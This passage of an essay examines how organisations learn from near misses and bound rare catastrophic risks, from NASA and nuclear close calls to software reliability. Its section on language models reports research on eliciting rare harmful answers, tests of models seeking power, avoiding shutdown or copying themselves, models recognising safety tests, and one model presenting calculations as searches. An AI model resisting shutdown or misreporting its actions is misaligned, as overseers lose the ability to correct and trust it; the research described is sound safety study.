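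Vaughan argued that NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's rules, reviewed the damage before each flight and sincerely believed it was safe to launch. Her account contradicts the popular story that they knowingly gambled with astronauts' lives. If she is right, telling managers to be honest and obey procedures would not have saved the crew.

Seventeen years later, foam destroyed Columbia. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris from the fuel tank to hit it, but foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which investigators had usable pictures. Maintenance crews repaired the damage and the shuttles flew again. After the foam loss on Atlantis in October 2002, NASA asked for an explanation by December, then postponed the deadline to 6 February 2003, but Columbia broke up on 1 February.

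The warnings were clearer afterwards than at the time. Harvard Medical School's *Ambiguous Threats* describes a talk by Amy Edmondson, who uses Columbia to teach leaders about risks that may turn out to be harmless. Most of the foam did no serious damage. But NASA had already lost Challenger after treating a series of near misses as evidence of safety, and it made the same mistake with Columbia, with different people and a different part. Even after a thorough public investigation of the first disaster, NASA had learned more about seals than about near misses.

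### When people do learn from close calls

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

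The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American flying, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the programme in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

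Houston, McClure and Crowe quote one such report from an airliner on its way to San Diego. At 10,800 feet the captain saw a Navy jet heading straight for them and pulled up. The two aircraft passed within about 100 feet of each other. The co-pilot looked out, "and the window was full of the S3". A passenger might never have known. Such reports can warn others only if someone has time to read them, and Houston and colleagues also found that NASA had limited staff to deal with a growing number of reports.

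Confidentiality encourages people to report problems, but someone still has to decide which of thousands of small oddities matter. A review published by LSE of *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae's book on airline safety, describes the working rules investigators use to interpret brief departures from normal. People whose schedule depends on the answer are probably not the best ones to do this work. Before the Challenger accident, the organisation at NASA that wanted to launch also decided whether the damaged O-rings were acceptable.

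Protecting people who report near misses seems to conflict with Dillon and Tinsley's complaint that nobody holds managers accountable for near misses. Punishing the co-pilot would have discouraged others from reporting. But a company can avoid punishing the person who reports and still review the decisions behind a project that succeeded by luck, as it would if the project had failed. Experiments offer some support for this: short messages about accountability and a project's importance made business students and NASA staff examine near misses more critically.

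In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for evidence that airlines become safer after near misses. Newswise reports that they studied 64 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, and that crews make errors on 68% of flights. Crashes are rare, but these small errors give airlines plenty to learn from, if they can pick out what matters.

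Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines improved after near misses of kinds that had caused accidents before, such as fires on board or ice on the wings. They did not learn from events that looked harmless, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been standing still. This is more hopeful than Madsen and Desai's finding that organisations launching rockets learned little from near misses. Madsen told the journal that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry.

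The result is less helpful for one-shot risks. Fire and ice look dangerous to an airline because they have already killed people, and near misses then remind it of the danger. A near miss with a danger that has never caused a full disaster would look more like the aircraft rolling on the runway. Madsen advises watching for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but has since become used to. NASA could have applied this test to seal damage and foam loss without waiting for an accident, since its own design documents ruled out both.

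Even an obvious danger can go uncorrected when near misses are reported. Helicopters and airliners had been passing too close to each other near Washington's Reagan National Airport for years, according to ThinkReliability, a company that sells accident analysis. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators then searched government data and found more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners since October 2021, 85 of them extremely close. The regulator had the records but did not act on the pattern until after the crash.

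### Nuclear close calls

Of the risks with a long list of near misses, nuclear war is the closest to a one-shot risk. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Nautilus, two of the submarine's three senior officers thought they were under full attack and wanted to fire the torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused, and the submarine surfaced and went home. Witnesses and historians disagree about how close the crew came to firing.

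Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner only weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

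Chatham House (2022) observes that human judgement has frequently averted nuclear near misses. How reassuring this is depends on how easily those judgements could have gone the other way. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine group and could as easily have sailed on another of its boats. Petrov, an engineer, later said that his colleagues, whose training was purely military, might well have passed the warning on as genuine.

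The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks governments have learned the wrong lesson from nuclear near misses. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that people are overconfident about how far leaders can control nuclear weapons, and that this overconfidence is itself dangerous. If luck helped to end a crisis peacefully, the outcome is weaker evidence of the skill of those who managed it. A government that ignores the role of luck will think it can manage the next crisis too, and may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, attributed its peaceful end to "plain dumb luck".

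Pelopidas also questions the common assumption that near misses should make leaders careful because nuclear weapons automatically frighten the people who deal with them, and fear makes them cautious. He studied how the French experienced and later interpreted the missile crisis, and found that some sources of overconfidence were especially strong in France. The last top decision-makers who had lived through the crisis had died by the time he wrote, so later leaders know it only as a story with a peaceful ending. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* adds that many leaders of newer nuclear powers face few institutional limits, which leaves more room for personal overconfidence.

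The opposing view is that luck alone can hardly explain so many escapes. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, argued in 2017 that most of the famous cases were not as close to nuclear war as people say, and that they ended well because leaders were prudent and the safeguards worked. The 1983 alarm gives this view some support. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would probably have wanted confirmation from radar before advising a counterattack. There were no missiles for radar to detect. Judging how close a false alarm came to nuclear war requires considering both the safeguards that failed and those that remained.

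The cryptographer Martin Hellman points out that nuclear crises are hard to treat like faults in a power station. A cooling pump either works or does not, but a crisis can be more or less severe, so there is no agreed point at which it becomes a near miss. The two sides could usefully examine whether the thing that prevented a disaster would do so again. A rule that radar must confirm a satellite warning works whoever is on duty, whereas the escape on Arkhipov's submarine depended on his being aboard. Many escapes involve both repeatable safeguards and luck, and Pelopidas's argument does not need every one of them to have been pure chance.

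Nuclear forces also lack much of what helps airlines learn. The Soviet authorities kept the 1983 alarm secret, and the public heard of it only in the 1990s. The story of the torpedo took forty years to reach a wide audience. During the Cold War, neither side could study the other's worst near misses, and outsiders could not study those of either side. Petrov reported honestly what had happened, but he later said that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not filling in the logbook.

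## What can a clean record or a small accident say about a catastrophe?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Pelopidas and Tertrais disagree about how much of this was luck. We can answer part of the question by calculating how high the yearly risk of nuclear war could have been while still leaving a fair chance of eighty years without one.

Suppose the event has the same probability *p* every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out a value of *p* if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that passes this test satisfies

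(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out, with 95% confidence, a death rate above about 3%.

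Eighty years without a nuclear war put an upper bound of about 3.7% on the annual risk. At that rate, a nuclear war would be about 98% likely within a century. Showing that the annual risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without one.

The 3.7% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Eighty clean years would also be unsurprising if the risk were 1% a year (a 45% chance) or 0.1% a year (92%). Over a century, the first rate makes a war 63% likely and the second about 10%. But the clean record is only about twice as likely under the lower rate, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. Arsenals and warning systems have changed since 1955, so perhaps only some of the eighty years are relevant to the risk today.

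*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such ceilings compounds their pessimism. If neither nuclear war nor some second catastrophe has happened in eighty years, adding the two ceilings gives 7.5% a year, but applying the rule of three once, to the chance of either happening, gives 3.7%.

### Testing software that must almost never fail

Software engineers can run a system many times before anyone's life depends on it, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that they soon meet the same limit. The usual requirement for critical systems in airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

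Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. They showed that an observer who starts with a certain kind of "complete ignorance", and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of a further *t* hours without one at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After any clean period, there is thus an even chance that the next period of the same length will be clean too. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which takes about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 114 years. A shorter test is enough only for someone who was nearly convinced beforehand. In one example, an observer who wants even odds of a million clean hours but will test for only 1,000 must essentially believe in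 the million hours from the start.

The same formula puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next century at 100/180, or 56%. This is much lower than 98% because it averages over all the possible rates instead of taking the highest one consistent with the record. However, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different ways of expressing initial ignorance give conflicting advice, and that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends starting from all the information available, which for a one-shot risk has to come from something other than a count of past disasters.

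Littlewood and Strigini looked for such information in software and found less than they needed. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault. The developer's track record helps a little. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes out of ten leave about an 8% chance of failure next time. Bridge builders can allow for what they don't know by making a bridge stronger than necessary, but software developers seldom have an equivalent option, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under heavier loads.

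Their practical advice was to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that faster computers had made much longer tests possible. But once engineers can run enough tests, they have to worry about whether the test equipment is right. Requirements had also risen, with a proposed British reactor calling for a protection system that fails at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B about twenty years earlier.

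They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They now wanted more attention to confidence in a claim, including the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no relevant faults. This could help with systems that run for decades. If engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a program is perfect, its chance of running without failure stays at least 90% however long it runs. It is hard to think of a comparable basis for confidence in peace between nuclear powers.

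### When a clean record reduces confidence

Later researchers dropped the assumption that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found that a system that never fails in testing can deserve less confidence than one that fails a few times.

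Suppose, for example, that a program is either good, failing in one situation out of a million, or bad, failing in one out of ten. An engineer considers these equally likely. There is also an even chance that the tests mistakenly repeat a single situation instead of covering many different ones.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the engineer should be 69% confident that the program is good. Some doubt remains because the tests may have kept repeating a situation that even a bad program can handle. After ten million tests without a failure, the engineer's confidence should fall to 53%. Even a good program would have failed about ten times by then if the tests had been varied, so they almost certainly were not. The engineer should be much more confident in a program that failed ten times in those ten million tests.

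Similarly, most years since 1945 have passed without a serious crisis between nuclear powers, so they may have tested the safeguards repeatedly under the same easy conditions.

Engineers can also release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which a company starts with limited use to keep the early risk small and expands as safe driving justifies more confidence. This makes sense for cars because a crash in the first stage does not prevent a second stage. It helps with a one-shot risk only if the early stages cannot cause the catastrophe.

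### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

The rule of three assumes that someone would be around to notice if the event had happened. But nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. In a 2010 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the record the *anthropic shadow* and argued that it makes people underestimate such risks.

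Suppose life begins on 1,000 planets. Giant asteroids hit half of them, and life survives one impact in ten. Observers eventually appear on 550 planets, 500 that had no impact and 50 that had one. Only 9% of the planets with observers have a giant crater, although asteroids hit 50% of all the planets. An astronomer who assumed that planets with observers were typical would underestimate the chance of an impact more than fivefold.

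The error is large only if the disaster kills nearly everyone. If life survived nine impacts out of ten, 47% of inhabited planets would have a crater, which is close to the true figure. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so this error should be small in estimates based on the record since 1945.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim that the shadow biases estimates of risk. One way to defend this position is to treat survival as evidence. Suppose astronomers are choosing between a dangerous theory, on which asteroids hit half of all planets, and a safe theory, on which they hit one in ten. Life again survives one impact in ten, and the astronomers' planet has no crater.

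| | Dangerous theory | Safe theory | Support for the safe theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planet ends up inhabited | 55% | 91% | 1.65 to 1 |
| An inhabited planet has no crater | 91% | 99% | 1.09 to 1 |
| A planet is inhabited and has no crater | 50% | 90% | 1.8 to 1 |

The astronomers know that their planet has no crater and that it is inhabited, which is more likely if the safe theory is true. Together, these two pieces of evidence favour the safe theory by 1.65 × 1.09, or 1.8 to 1. An indestructible observer watching the planet from outside would reach the same conclusion, so there is no shadow when both pieces are counted. Believers in the shadow consider the missing crater almost worthless as evidence because they look only at the second row.

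The disagreement is about whether people may use their own existence as evidence in this way. In a large enough universe, somebody would be around to ask the question under either theory. A believer in the shadow can therefore say that the astronomers' existence is not evidence either way, which removes the first row and brings the shadow back. More data about asteroids would not settle this. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the shadow but thinks that in most plausible cases it would shorten the Earth's habitable future only by a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves at least millions of years. Even if Thomas is right, a short clean record remains weak evidence, because the rule of three still applies.

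### Counting precursors

Investigators can learn more from a clean record if they look at the events that nearly ended it. If every catastrophe begins with a recognisable precursor, then

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe.

If two precursors occur each decade, and each has a 1% to 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% to 2% a year. Over a century, the risk is between 18% and 87%.

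The first factor comes from counting, but the second is harder to estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on it for decades. A review group advised the NRC to analyse precursors in 1978, and the agency set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Power companies report faults and unplanned shutdowns. A national laboratory screens the reports, usually 100 to 200 a year, and discards about 85% of them. For most of the rest, analysts enter what went wrong into a computer model of the plant, which includes its safeguards and how often each one fails. They then calculate the chance that enough of the remaining safeguards would also have failed for the reactor core to be damaged.

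Suppose a plant loses power from the grid and has two safeguards left, each of which fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, the chance of core damage is 1 in 10,000. If one was already out for repair, the chance is 1 in 100. When a safeguard is broken for months but no emergency occurs, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that time. An event generally counts as a precursor if the chance, or the increase in it, is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

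The number of events counted as precursors depends partly on where analysts set the threshold, as two cases in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) show. In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power and shut down, and its emergency generators and pumps started. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million, which made the event a precursor. In March of that year a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire and burned for 41 minutes. The analysts put the chance of core damage higher, at 6 in a million, but the event was not a precursor because the threshold for shutdowns varies between plants and Waterford's was 18 in a million.

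The number of precursors is also a poor guide to the danger. American plants had 74 between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, but two of them made up about 65% of the total risk. The agency found no rising trend and took this as a sign that its oversight was working, which seems too confident. With about seven precursors a year, the statistical test could easily miss a moderate change, and no test can find a trend in the two events that matter most.

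Core damage also does not always lead to a catastrophe, as Three Mile Island showed, so an estimate of the risk of a major release must include the probability that core damage leads to one, which is itself uncertain.

For a one-shot risk such as nuclear war, nobody has a comparable model. The 1% to 10% in the example above is only a guess, and the rate of precursors is uncertain too. If investigators see two precursors in a decade, the long-run average could plausibly be from 0.24 to 7.2 a decade. Combining the two ranges puts the yearly risk between about 0.02% and 7%, a range too wide to guide most decisions.

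Counting the precursors that ended harmlessly does not help either. At two a decade, eighty years would contain 16 precursors. If none became a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/16 for the chance that one does. Multiplying this by 0.2 precursors a year gives 3.75% a year, the same ceiling as applying the rule directly to eighty years without a catastrophe (3/80). Studying precursors adds information only if analysts can work out how each event would have continued and what stopped it.

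### Safeguards that fail together

Such an analysis can go badly wrong if one cause defeats several safeguards at once, which is a *common-cause failure*. Suppose a plant has four safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 emergencies:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

Now suppose that in 1% of emergencies a flood, a power cut or a wrong instruction disables all four. The chance that they all fail becomes

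0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101,

or about one in 100. The plant is a hundred times more dangerous than its designers calculated. A fifth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, since it would reduce the total only from 1.01% to 1.00%.

Testing the safeguards separately would hardly reveal a common cause that disables all four 1% of the time, because each would fail 10.9% of the time instead of 10%. Engineers would have to test all four together under realistic conditions. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 emergencies without a joint failure to rule out such a cause with 95% confidence. At two emergencies a decade, this would take about 1,500 years.

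Safeguards can fail together even when they have no part or designer in common. Littlewood and Strigini discussed having separate teams write different versions of a program, in the hope that one version would be right when another was wrong. Experiments showed that this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Some teams made similar mistakes, but even versions with nothing in common tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

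For example, each of four programs might fail on 82% of hard inputs and 2% of easy ones. If one input in ten is hard, each program fails 10% of the time overall. But all four fail together on 4.5% of inputs, 450 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The NRC's records are consistent with this. The two events that accounted for most of the ten-year risk were both losses of grid power, which affect much of a plant's equipment at once. The bomber at Thule had the same weakness, since one crash could have silenced both it and the radar base.

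A near miss in which three safeguards failed and the fourth worked is hard to interpret if the safeguards may share a weakness. The fourth may have been independent of the others, or it may have been vulnerable to the same cause and escaped by chance. Analysts who multiply the four separate failure rates to estimate the chance that all four fail are assuming that the safeguards are independent.

### Heinrich's triangle

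Small accidents are far more common than precursors of a catastrophe, so we could learn a lot from them if they had the same causes as catastrophes. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that they do in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing accidents at the bottom.

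The idea is plausible when the minor and serious accidents are of the same kind. A worker who trips on a loose cable usually gets up, sometimes breaks a wrist and very occasionally dies. Removing the cable prevents all three outcomes, and the minor falls show where the cable is.

It is much less plausible for accidents of different kinds. Suppose a refinery has 300 slips a year and a small chance of an explosion. Better floors might halve the slips but would not fix a faulty valve. Managers who trusted the triangle would wrongly conclude that they had also halved the risk of an explosion. Something like this happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in March 2005. Investigators found that BP had treated a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe.

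Critics also object to the picture itself. *Zero as a Semiotic*, a post on a safety blog, argues that the pyramid makes people think of causes as a hierarchy that they can measure in ratios. Even if it does, the ratios could still be right. The nuclear figures are better evidence against a general ratio. Among 74 events that the NRC had selected because they could lead to core damage, two carried more risk than all the others combined. A count that included every minor injury at the plants would be even less informative about that risk.

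A defensible version of Heinrich's claim is therefore that minor and major accidents share causes when they lie on the same path. People can apply this only if they already know the path, and they may not if the catastrophe has never happened.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of AI language models have an advantage over nuclear analysts because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times and see how often it gives a harmful answer. But a test may contain a few thousand questions, while users ask billions every day, so a model can pass the test and still give dangerous answers after its release.

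*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict these failures from small tests. It estimated each question's *elicitation probability*, the fraction of times the question would produce a harmful answer if asked again and again, rather than only recording whether it produced one in the test. A question that the model has always refused to answer may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. A test with no harmful answers can therefore still show how close each question came to producing one.

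The highest elicitation probability in a set of questions rises as the set grows. The logarithm of this probability tends to shrink towards zero by roughly the same factor each time the number of questions is multiplied by ten. The researchers fitted a line to the ten most dangerous questions in the test and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

With invented figures, the forecast works like this:

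| Number of questions | Expected highest elicitation probability | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

Each exponent is two-thirds of the one before. A small error in the test can become much larger in the forecast. If the second figure had by chance been 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be about 1 in 310.

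Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast what would happen with up to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous question were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method based on average behaviour did so 72% of the time.

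They also tested whether models would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the tests were multiple-choice questions, and a model may choose one answer in a test and act differently on a real task.

The method's main assumption is that test questions come from the same source as questions after release. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of questions, but after release, attackers change their approach when one fails and ordinary users find new uses for the model. The method also assumes that the most dangerous questions in a small test already follow the pattern that extreme cases follow. The researchers checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as in the test. They expected the pattern to hold for billions of questions but lacked the resources to check.

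Most of their experiments also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took a lot of computation. To estimate that broader chance, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected harmful answers from the altered version, and corrected for how much less likely the original model was to give each one. This required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model.

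Their results show that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took one answer to each. When they took 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Testing only one wording can also make a model look safer than it is. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, but a close paraphrase had a 19% chance.

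In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare behaviours by breaking them into a series of more likely steps. They generated prompts, kept those that produced the most extreme answers, searched near them for worse ones, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. If each of five steps has a one-in-ten chance, the whole sequence has a chance of 1 in 100,000, which can be estimated without running 100,000 tests. This resembles precursor analysis, except that the researchers can produce as many precursors as they like. They studied harmless failures such as endless repetition, and they warn that their probabilities depend on artificially generated prompts and do not predict how often users will see the behaviour.

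OpenAI instead made its tests more like real use. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it took users' recent conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had a new model write another. It then compared the rate of bad behaviour in these answers with the rate after the new model's release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Models often recognise safety tests, but this method avoided that problem. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, but almost all of the traditional tests.

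Some forecasts were much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 did calculations in a browser tool and presented them as searches 21 times as often as the researchers had predicted. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Across 20 kinds of bad behaviour, their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model, though they were more accurate for the behaviours that changed most.

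OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. To find such failures, the company still relies on people and programs that deliberately try to provoke them. These searches can prove that a failure is possible, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

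## Have precautions ever been adopted before the first disaster?

Tests, precursors and clean records still leave the size of a risk very uncertain, so people have to decide how cautious to be without knowing the odds. Wildavsky thought they were usually too cautious. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote to the journal *American Scientist* to attack "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm.

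Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, argued that this rule prevents people from gaining the knowledge that makes them safer. The first models of almost anything are unreliable, and later ones improve because users discover the faults and makers correct them. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Proving that something will do no harm is also expensive, because people can always imagine another way for it to go wrong. They may spend so much on imaginary dangers that they have little left when a real one surprises them.

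Wildavsky therefore generally preferred *resilience*, the ability to recover from trouble, to *anticipation*, the attempt to prevent it. He and Adam Wildavsky explained in an Econlib article that anticipation requires people to know what the harm would be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience needs wealth, knowledge and organisation, which are useful against many dangers, including those nobody predicted. Wildavsky and Nichols also warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that one safety system in a reactor may interfere with another, so adding more often fails to make the plant safer.

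The argument works well when the losses are limited. Suppose a new machine will kill 50 people before its makers correct it, and will then save 100 people a year. Within a year of the correction, a ban would have caused more deaths than it prevented. But if there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that the first machine kills everybody, the later benefits don't compensate for that risk, because there may be nobody left to receive them.

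Wildavsky made some allowance for this. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that when the slightest error might spread and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". They immediately warned that the disasters that might happen are potentially limitless, and that a society could exhaust itself preparing for ones that never come. In his letter the next year, Wildavsky proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the others as they appeared.

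Wildavsky's later book set a stricter condition for anticipation. As Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, he preferred it only when people can predict the danger and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he recommended relying more on resilience, since precautions might do more harm than good. This advice doesn't fit one-shot risks well, because they may be both poorly understood and impossible to recover from.

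Short also doubted that trial and error deserved so much credit for modern safety. Many hazards existed before scientists discovered them, and governments improved public health partly by monitoring it closely, which is a form of anticipation. Risky trials also often benefit some people while their errors hurt others.

### Making the errors survivable

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why dangerous civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States. Both had worked for Lindblom, who described policy-making as muddling through. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find that regulators had done a poor job, but concluded that regulators had been surprisingly sensible. They identified five strategies, though no regulator had used all of them fully.

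1. **Protect against the hazard.** Regulators can ban an activity, limit it, stop errors from turning into accidents, contain the accidents or reduce the harm they do.
2. **Proceed cautiously.** When nobody knows how bad the danger is, regulators can plan for the worst case instead of the likeliest one. They can also require developers to show that a technology is safe, instead of waiting for critics to show that it is dangerous.
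3. **Test.** Researchers deliberately look for the danger under controlled conditions.
4. **Learn from experience.** Regulators watch for mishaps that get past the precautions, and correct what caused them.
5. **Set priorities.** American companies used more than 60,000 chemicals, and researchers had tested only about 2,000 adequately for their ability to cause cancer. Someone had to choose which to examine next.

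The strategies work best in sequence. Protection comes first, so that people can survive their errors. Testing and experience then reduce the uncertainty, and regulators tighten or relax the original precautions accordingly. This partly answers Wildavsky, because it allows trial and error once precautions are in place to keep the errors small.

### Recombinant DNA

Morone and Woodhouse found the most complete example in *recombinant DNA* research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed taking DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals and inserting it into a common gut bacterium. He cancelled the experiment after some of his colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic of an unknown disease.

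In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they voluntarily did. The following February, scientists at an international conference at Asilomar in California agreed to continue the moratorium on especially risky experiments and drew up safety rules for the rest. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from this research.

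The guidelines prohibited six types of experiment and sorted the others by possible danger. The most hazardous of the permitted experiments required airlocks, showers and equipment to decontaminate the air. Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped the laboratory. They usually used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a gut bacterium.

Researchers then tested the fears one at a time. They fed volunteers up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within a few days. For two years they checked 64 laboratory workers who handled the strain with only ordinary precautions, and never found it in their stools. But the bacteria could survive in the gut under some conditions, such as in people taking antibiotics, so the NIH added rules for laboratory staff.

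Researchers also tried to create a dangerous organism on purpose. They put a virus's DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and far less often than the virus alone would have. Most scientists found this reassuring, but a few critics pointed out that the one harmful combination had opened a new route to infection.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, and by spring 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment. In 1977 alone, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none reached the floor of either house.

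Some critics thought scientists played down their doubts once they faced outside regulation. The NIH also funded the research it regulated, so scientists who wanted grants had a reason not to annoy it. Morone and Woodhouse replied that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest, yet experts continued to argue openly about nuclear power. They thought the difference was that biologists could test their claims.

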